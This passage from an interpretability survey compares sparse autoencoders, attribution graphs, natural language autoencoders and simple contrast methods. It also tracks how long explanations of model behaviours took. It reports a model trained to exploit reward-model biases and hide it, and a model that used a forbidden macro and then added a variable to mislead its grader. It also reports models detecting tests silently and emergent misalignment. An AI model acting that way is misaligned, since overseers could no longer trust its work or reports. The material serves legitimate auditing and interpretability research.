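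An SAE's errors also matter less in this kind of work. A latent for protests that is inactive on half the headlines about protests is a poor detector, but its label still gives researchers a concept to test. They can mark which headlines are about protests directly, then test whether the concept predicts clicks without using the latent.

The distinction fits the published results well, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing them, and it doesn't show that any particular discovery required an SAE. Their two main examples from inside language models, addition and rhyme, both come from Anthropic's attribution graphs. Other researchers had already found much of the same structure for addition with Fourier fits and neuron patching. The argument therefore depends on whether researchers could also have made the other discoveries with a method that takes less compute.

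### Known and unknown entities

When asked about an unfamiliar person or film, language models sometimes make up facts and sometimes answer that they don't know. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked inside two Gemma 2 models for the difference between these cases. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

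They ran public SAEs on the activation at the last token of each name. They scored each latent by how much more often it was active on unknown names than on known ones, or the reverse, as Joad and colleagues later did for refusal. To find latents that work for any kind of entity, they took each latent's lowest score across the four types and chose the latent whose lowest score was highest. A latent that scores 0.9 for players, films and cities but 0.2 for songs would lose to one that scores 0.6 for all four.

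The best "unknown" latent was active on an invented player called Wilson Brown and on the misspelt "Michael Joordan". Adding its direction made the smaller chat model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could make it refuse a question about a famous player. Editing the weights so that the model couldn't write along this direction sharply reduced refusals. The direction works partly by reducing how much later heads attend to the name when extracting facts about it. However, the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in a Llama model, and the added vector was about twice as long as the activations.

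Ferrando and colleagues had a hypothesis before they looked at any latent. They had already sorted the entities into known and unknown, so they could have subtracted one group's average activation from the other's without a dictionary. Their main steering experiments compare the latents with random latents, not with this difference. Other work suggests that a simple method would have succeeded. As Ferrando and colleagues mention, Gottesman and Geva had already linked probes on an entity's activations to how accurately a model answers questions about it. Son and colleagues later used subtraction in six models to find directions for refusals due to missing knowledge.

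The dictionary did make one result easier to interpret. Ferrando and colleagues also searched for latents that separated right answers from wrong ones before the model had answered. The best had a modest AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on news reports where the cause of a fire was still under investigation or the police hadn't disclosed someone's condition, so it seems to represent missing information in general. Researchers can find such examples for a probe too, but they first have to run it over a large body of text.

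In Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph for a question about an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, the "can't answer" features received input from features that are active whenever a user talks to the assistant. For Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppressed the "can't answer" features. Declining to answer therefore seems to be the default, which the model overrides when it recognises a name. A difference of means between known and unknown names would probably have missed this, because it gives a direction from one group to the other but doesn't show which behaviour is the default.

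The same circuit helped explain a hallucination. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one he didn't write. Some of the known-entity features were active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. Suppressing the known-entity features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The account is incomplete, though. Activating the features for unknown names didn't make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, and many interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity.

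### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". In the graph, "rabbit" traced back to features that were active on the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "it" led to features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

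Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the dictionary lacked them or because the model didn't always plan. Discoveries like this one are far from routine, since only about a quarter of the researchers' graphs were satisfying overall.

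*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested for planning without a dictionary in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The first lines in the prompts ended in words from ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight". The researchers subtracted the mean activations for one family from those for another, using 85 lines from each, and added 1.5 times the resulting vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. Most models then rhymed with the new sound about as often as they had rhymed with the original one.

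This doesn't prove that the models plan. The activation for the first line's last word has to encode its sound, and a model could make no use of the rhyme until the end of the second line, then attend to that word. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* uses a stricter criterion for planning.

 This 2025 paper counts a representation as a plan only if it also influences the words that lead up to the rhyme.

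Maar and colleagues tested for planning by deleting the first line and the final word of each couplet and having the model fill in the final word again. If the model hadn't planned, the remaining words should lead to the original rhyme no more often than chance. In every model they did so more often than chance, and after steering they tended to lead to the new rhyme. In one couplet, steering Gemma 2 9B changed "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". Steering also worked on questions. Steering at the question mark towards "heart" and away from "eye" made the models write "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun.

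Only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B responded strongly to steering at the line break, where Claude's plan had been. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared probes with patching at this position in the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced the activation there with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma 3 27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of its completions, but the largest Qwen and Llama models almost never did. A researcher using only a probe could easily have concluded that all three models use a plan stored there. Ma and Rui also traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, again without a dictionary.

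*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used transcoders on open models and found less planning. Larger models showed little sign of a plan when they began the second line, and features for the end of a line later directed the models' attention back to the rhyme. This finding is compatible with Maar and colleagues' results, because the two attention heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B mainly affect words towards the end of the line. Many open models may therefore plan a few words ahead but not a whole line.

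A contrast could thus have revealed much of this, and would have required writing a few hundred lines of verse. Lindsey and colleagues used a dictionary of 30 million features, which requires far more resources to produce. Steering with a difference of means was an established method by 2024, and researchers had already reported signs of planning in other tasks. But Maar and colleagues describe the work on Claude as the first study of planning in poetry, and it gave them the idea for their own. The graph also identified the candidate words, whereas the main experiments by Maar and colleagues steered towards a sound.

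The graph supports the discovery argument well, although Lindsey and colleagues were already asking whether the model planned or improvised, and that question is enough to design a contrast. They learned from the graph that their expected answer was wrong and where to look for the right one.

### Putting activations into words

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that trains language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences, without needing a contrast or a dictionary. One motive, according to Anthropic's shorter post *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is that people still have to interpret the complex output of SAEs and attribution graphs.

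A natural language autoencoder (NLA) starts as two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a token and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor reads only this text and produces an activation ĥ. Training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

This is an SAE's reconstruction objective, with text replacing the list of active latents. The trained NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

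Nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable or true. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French had little effect on the reconstruction, so the descriptions don't seem to contain a hidden code.

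False statements are a bigger problem. On a text about Korean historical records, the NLA got the subject right but named a source the text never mentions. The researchers trust general themes, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, more than details. They also warn that the verbaliser, being a full language model, might infer things the activation doesn't contain.

Researchers tried the method on the "grab it" couplet in Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the description of the model's activations mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". The steering direction still comes from a subtraction, but it required only two descriptions,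 not a collection of examples.

Other methods train a model to answer questions about an activation, which Karvonen and colleagues call an activation oracle. Oracles are easier to direct than an NLA, but the researcher needs a question, much as they need a concept to build a contrast. The question can also suggest the answer. An oracle asked whether a user is Russian may make a plausible guess.

The main stage of NLA training took 1.5 days on 16 H100s for Gemma 3 27B, or about 576 GPU-hours. Ameisen and colleagues estimate more than that for a cross-layer transcoder on a model a third of the size, although an NLA reads only one layer. Running an NLA takes a lot of compute because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

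### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

A hard test of discovery is to find something that the developers have hidden. In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues introduced a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku for this purpose. Its training data included fake documents about an invented University of Oxford study of reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 things that reward models supposedly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it did so. An auditor has to discover the odd habits and also what connects them, which is that the model has learned that they exploit errors in reward models.

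According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes at this task depended on access to the training data. Bricken and colleagues found that AI agents could solve it with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but not with one whose training data lacked the fake documents. The first SAE may therefore have worked largely as a search engine for those documents. This weakens the discovery argument, because an SAE can miss a concept that is rare or absent in its training data.

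Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and varied the agents' tools. This time they trained both the SAE and the NLA on general text without the fake documents. Agents that could only talk to the model and use the NLA found the root cause. Typically, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply, and found descriptions that mentioned known reward model biases. The SAE didn't reliably help. It had a latent for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the habits.

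The NLA had an advantage in the comparison because it started as a copy of the audited model, which had already learned from the fake documents. The verbaliser may therefore have recalled the documents instead of reading them from the activation. The output is still useful to an auditor, but it is weaker evidence about what the activation contained. The result also depended on the layer, as NLAs trained at a later layer described individual habits but didn't mention reward models.

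A difference of means would not have helped at the start, because the auditor had no reason to contrast text about reward models with anything else. The successful tool that needed the fewest resources was search over the pretraining data, which doesn't involve looking inside the model. Agents that could search only this data often tried "reward model" or a similar query and found the documents almost at once, and adding the NLA didn't help. Agents with access to all the training data did worse, because they mostly searched the data from later stages. Outside auditors rarely have any of this data, so methods that work without it matter most to them.

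### Unexpected behaviour in new models

Anthropic also used NLAs in pre-release audits of new models to study behaviour that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka and long before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers suspected that the model had learned from faulty training data to guess a user's native language. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

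Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could have tested this suspicion with a probe for the user's language, but they doubt that they would have thought of the right question without the NLA. Searching the training data for English prompts with non-English replies is a fairly obvious step that might also have found the fault.

In another case, Opus 4.6 used a tool to do a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this, since features for "ends in 91" were already active on the question. The graph also showed that the model attended more to its own answer than to the tool's.

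In a more worrying example from the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the model used a macro in a task despite instructions not to, then added a variable indicating that it hadn't. The NLA described the variable as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model never wrote anything about misleading a grader.

The researchers also used NLAs to check whether Opus 4.6 could tell that it was being tested. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if the NLA's description of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts showed awareness by this measure in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never expressed suspicion in its output. To validate the measure, they steered the model using differences between its activations on a prompt that described a test and on a matched control. Steering towards the idea of a test made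 signs of awareness more common in the NLA's descriptions, and steering away made them less common.

Here the researchers knew the concept in advance, and they acknowledge that a linear probe might have detected it too. The NLA was more useful for the language switching, where they didn't know what to look for. The NLA describes what an activation contains but not how the model computed it, so they still needed an attribution graph to see how the model chose between the two answers in the rigged tool case.

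## The dated record: how long explanations took

Only dates can show whether explanations now arrive sooner, since benchmarks and case studies compare how good the explanations are. The table lists seven behaviours in order of their first public report. Each lag runs from that report to the first explanation, by any method, that reached at least the causal level. Several start dates are debatable, so the brackets give a later defensible date and the lag from it.

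| Behaviour | First public report | First explained without a dictionary | First explained by an SAE or graph | Level of the first explanation | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Feb 2019 (May 2020) | Mar 2022* | – | Algorithmic in small models, mostly correlational in large ones | 37 (22) |
| Addition in language models | May 2020 (June 2021) | June 2024 | Mar 2025 | Causal | 49 (36) |
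| Grokking | May 2021 (Jan 2022) | Aug 2022 | – | Algorithmic | 15 (7) |
| Truth | Sept 2021 (Dec 2022) | June 2023 | – | Causal | 21 (6) |
| Refusal | Nov 2022 (July 2023) | By Dec 2023 | By Mar 2025 | Causal | 13 (5) |
| Made-up facts about entities | Nov 2022 (July 2023) | 2026 | Nov 2024 | Causal | 24 (16) |
| Emergent misalignment | Feb 2025 | June 2025* | June 2025 | Causal | 4 |

The explanations made without a dictionary used simple methods, except the two marked with an asterisk. A dash means no dictionary study contributed to the first explanation.

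### How the start date changes the lag

Grokking has unusually clear dates, but the time it took to explain still varies almost threefold, from about 7 to 20 months, depending on which versions of the discovery and the explanation are counted. The paper by Power and colleagues that reported grokking is number 20 on the *Accepted Papers* list of *The Role of Mathematical Reasoning in General Artificial Intelligence*, a workshop held on 7 May 2021 at the machine learning conference ICLR. They posted it on arXiv in January 2022, and most later work cites that version. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) published the explanation as a blog post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, on 15 August 2022, and it came out as a paper in January 2023.

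| | Blog post, August 2022 | Paper, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| From the workshop, May 2021 | 15 months | 20 months |
| From arXiv, January 2022 | 7 months | 12 months |

The explanation took seven months or 20, depending on how the time is counted, so the record can be used to argue that it came quickly or that it didn't. Both figures cover only the explanation of what the network computes, not of why it generalises so late.

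The start date for truth depends on how the puzzle is defined. In September 2021, Lin and colleagues posted a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods. A narrower puzzle is why a model would state something it apparently knows to be false. Marks and Tegmark illustrate this with a December 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that assistants tell more falsehoods to users whose biography suggests little education. Burns and colleagues published their unsupervised probe that same month, so the narrower definition gives no predictive lag. Li and colleagues steered models with a difference of means in June 2023, a few months before Marks and Tegmark's more systematic study.

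Refusal and made-up facts have no clear discovery date. Companies trained their models to refuse, and language models invented facts long before ChatGPT. Both rows start with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which made these behaviors widely known. The later start date is July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2, a chat model that outside researchers could examine. Arditi and Obeso described their first refusal experiments five months after Llama 2's release. The better-known post by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, followed in April 2024, nine months after the release, and the paper in June, 11 months after it.

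Across all seven behaviours, the median lag is 21 months from the earlier start dates and 7 months from the later ones, so the claim that researchers explain behaviours "within months" depends heavily on which start dates are used.

### An early comparison: induction heads

In-context learning is a model's ability to use information from earlier in a text without any change to its weights. Researchers noticed it in GPT-2 in 2019, and it drew wide attention with GPT-3 in May 2020, when a few examples in a prompt were enough to teach the model a task. In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that most of this ability comes from one mechanism.

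An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. Suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the next one, so the activation for "sat" records that it came after "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head attends to "sat" because it came after "cat" before, and raises its probability as the next token. The rule works for any pair of tokens. The researchers identified these heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens.

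"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" covered 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. It measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This gap appeared abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the change in in-context learning shifted with them.

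The evidence was strongest for small models without MLPs, whose mechanism the same group had already worked out in December 2021. For large models, Olsson and colleagues call their evidence for the main claim correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later tested somewhat larger models by removing all their induction heads. On an artificial sequence task, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

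As with grokking, it took longer to explain why the mechanism forms. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training in a simplified transformer stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and found that only three of those dimensions account for the head's appearance. The time until the head appears grows with the square of the context length.

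Olsson and colleagues read weights, removed attention heads and watched models train. They used neither an SAE nor a difference of means, so an explanation achieved without an SAE isn't necessarily a success for simple methods.

### Which tools existed in time

SAEs for language models date from autumn 2023, and Anthropic's attribution graphs from March 2025. In-context learning, grokking and truth had already been explained before either appeared, so neither can have sped up those explanations. The first refusal experiments came out in December 2023 and relied on patching and averages. Arditi and colleagues list early SAE research among the inspirations for their 2024 paper, so it may have influenced them indirectly. Zhou and colleagues published their Fourier features for addition nine months before Anthropic's graph. That leaves made-up facts and emergent misalignment as the only two behaviours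 whose first causal explanation these tools could have sped up.

Simple methods may explain why a particular lag was short, but by the same test they are too old to be the only reason if lags have become shorter over time. Marks and Tegmark note that their corrected probe is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936. Anyone with access to GPT-2's activations in 2019 could have subtracted one average from another.

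### Removing each kind of study

As another test, the table shows how long the causal explanation of each behaviour would have taken after excluding every study that used one kind of tool. For cases still open, the time is counted up to December 2026.

| Behaviour | Actual lag | Without SAEs and graphs | Without simple methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Addition in language models | 49 | 49 | 53 |
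| Grokking | 15 | 15 | Still open after 67 |
| Truth | 21 | 21 | Still open after 63 |
| Refusal | 13 | 13 | Up to 28 |
| Made-up facts about entities | 24 | 38 or more | 24 |
| Emergent misalignment | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Removing the dictionaries lengthens one lag, and removing the simple methods lengthens four. The figures overstate both effects, because researchers would probably have found some of the same explanations with other methods. Ferrando and colleagues could have used a difference of means in 2024, and researchers without probes would probably have looked for truth among SAE latents by now. A strict ban on averages would also have disrupted the SAE studies of refusal and emergent misalignment, which used averages to choose their latents.

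The result for emergent misalignment is less secure than it appears from the equal figures. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* appeared on 8 June 2025, ten days before OpenAI announced its SAE study. It extracted steering vectors from the weight changes that fine-tuning made in one layer of a Qwen model. The vectors reproduced only part of the misalignment, and the post concluded that one vector at one layer probably doesn't capture the whole effect.

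An earlier post, *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, used gradients to find a vector that made a smaller Qwen model write one piece of harmful code. The vector also made the model's answers to unrelated questions more harmful. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, the model mentioned Hitler in 17 of 100 answers with one such vector and in none without it. But vectors trained on different pieces of code had a median cosine similarity of only 0.27, and the experiment needed a second vector to stop the model from refusing.

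Both posts provide causal evidence without a dictionary, but their methods weren't simple, because the vectors had to be trained. Neither post gave the cause a readable name, whereas OpenAI could name it using its latents. Nadaf also credits Soligo and colleagues with showing in 2025 that models misaligned in separate training runs converge on nearly the same direction. Without SAEs, researchers could probably have controlled the behaviour just as soon, but would have taken longer to describe it as a change of persona.

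At the predictive level, removing SAEs makes little difference to when the first detector appeared. Removing simple methods excludes the early truth probes. It also delays the prediction of made-up facts from 19 months to 24, because it excludes the probes that Gottesman and Geva had published by June 2024.

The losses are more balanced at the algorithmic level. Without simple methods, the record would lack the explanation of grokking and the number helix, although it would keep the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found by patching neurons. Without dictionaries, it would lack the finding that Claude declines to answer by default until it recognises a name, which no contrast study has replaced, and the graphs that trace a refusal back to particular dangers. Four months after those graphs, Zhao and colleagues used contrasts to separate harmfulness from refusal, but they recovered less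 of the chain.

### Behaviours that never enter the list

All seven behaviours are in the table because researchers explained them, at least in part. Leaving out unexplained behaviours makes the typical lag look shorter than it is. Suppose researchers explain three behaviours after 4, 7 and 14 months, and two others are still unexplained after 30 and 40 months. The median of the three explained cases is 7 months, but the two open cases have already lasted longer than any of them, and an estimate should account for that.

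The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, does so by tracking the share of cases that remain open. At each explanation, it multiplies this share by the fraction of the cases still being followed that stay open:

- After 4 months, one of five cases closes: 4/5 = 0.80
- After 7 months, one of the remaining four closes: 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60
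- After 14 months, one of the remaining three closes: 0.60 × 2/3 = 0.40

The share first falls below one half at 14 months, so the median is 14, twice the figure for the explained cases alone.

Applied to the real list at the algorithmic level, the method gives no median because the share still open never falls below 69%. Grokking counts as explained after 15 months and in-context learning, in small models, after 37. The other five have at best a partial account. Emergent misalignment has been open for 22 months, refusal and made-up facts for 49 each, truth for 63 and addition for 79. With only seven cases, one judgement about what counts as an explanation can change the result. If the helix paper of February 2025 counts as a full explanation of addition, the median becomes 57 months.

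Emergent misalignment shows how differently people can make that judgement. In August 2025, two months after OpenAI's study, Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered the effect, told Quanta Magazine that they still lacked a full explanation (*The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, 2025). In May 2026, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) left measuring how a model keeps its personas apart internally to future work. In August 2026, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) linked the relevant SAE latents in four open models to web pages about villains and domination. This helps explain where the personas came from, but not how a persona leads to a particular answer.

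Selection can also create a false trend. Suppose researchers report three new behaviours every January and always explain one after 6 months, one after 18 and one after 48. By the end of 2026, they have explained all three from January 2022, with an average lag of 24 months. They have explained only two from January 2025, with an average lag of 12 months, and one from January 2026, after 6 months. A list of explained behaviours would show the average lag falling from 24 months to 6 even though researchers had not become faster, because recent behaviours can only be on the list if they were explained quickly.

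### Is there any shortening to explain?

In the order of the first table, the lags are 37, 49, 15, 21, 13, 24 and 4 months. Measured from the later start dates, they are 22, 36, 7, 6, 5, 16 and 4 months. In both series, the lags are shorter for behaviours reported from 2021 onwards than for the two reported by 2020. Among the later behaviours, the first series falls further only because of emergent misalignment, and the second hardly falls at all. Emergent misalignment is also weak evidence of a trend, because it could not have entered the table with a lag of more than 22 months.

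The sample therefore suggests that lags became shorter in the early 2020s, but it doesn't establish that they have kept shortening since. Lags were already shorter for grokking in 2022 and truth in 2023, before SAEs could have contributed. Seven hand-picked cases can't show much more than this, and the two slowest involve broad abilities of language models from a time when few people were trying to explain how such models work internally.

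Open weights are a plausible cause of the drop. Li and colleagues, Marks and Tegmark, and Arditi and Obeso all worked on open Llama models, and the last two studies came out within five months of Llama 2's release. But open weights alone did not lead to a quick explanation of addition. GPT-J had been public since June 2021, three years before Zhou and colleagues published their work on Fourier features. Explaining grokking didn't require open weights, because anyone could train the small networks involved.

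Knowledge carried over from earlier cases probably explains more. Arditi and colleagues drew on earlier work on truth and steering, and Wang and colleagues at OpenAI cited their refusal result in turn. Addition is another example. In a later review of the grokking post, Nanda described its techniques as specific to modular addition and not very useful on real models, but hoped they would help explain how language models add. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (August 2023), Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues also thought it unclear how the techniques would apply to the largest models. Ten months later, Zhou and colleagues found the same kind of waves in GPT-2-XL.

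Pearce and colleagues first built a network with 20 parameters whose solution to modular addition they could follow by eye. In the same article, they then recognised its star-shaped pattern in a trained network with 3,216 parameters. Someone who already knows what a mechanism looks like can identify it much faster in the next model.

Some researchers also worked on several of these explanations. Nanda co-wrote explanations of in-context learning, grokking, refusal and made-up facts, and Tegmark co-wrote studies of grokking, truth and addition. The refusal post came out of a training programme in which Nanda supervised the researchers. The seven lags are therefore not independent, and some of the speed may come from the experience of a few people and their students.

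The field also grew. Nanda reported that the grokking paper had received over 100 citations in less than a year, though many were perfunctory, and that at least one student had entered the field because of it. With more researchers, someone is more likely to start on a new behaviour immediately, as several groups did with emergent misalignment. Shared software also makes a quick start more likely. Nanda and Lieberum published their analysis as a notebook that others could run. Marks and Tegmark released their code, as did Arditi and colleagues. The dates don't show how much each of these influences contributed, because they all increased over the same years.

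AI assistance is the easiest of these causes to see in the methods. Arditi and colleagues used a language model to judge whether replies were safe. OpenAI used language models to write the bad advice for its experiments and grade the answers, and the one-shot post used an open Llama model as its grader because of a limited budget. The 2022 analysis of grokking needed no AI assistance, since a program can check every sum. Automated writing and grading save time on experiments with open-ended behaviour, whether they use contrasts or dictionaries, so they can't explain a difference in speed between the two.
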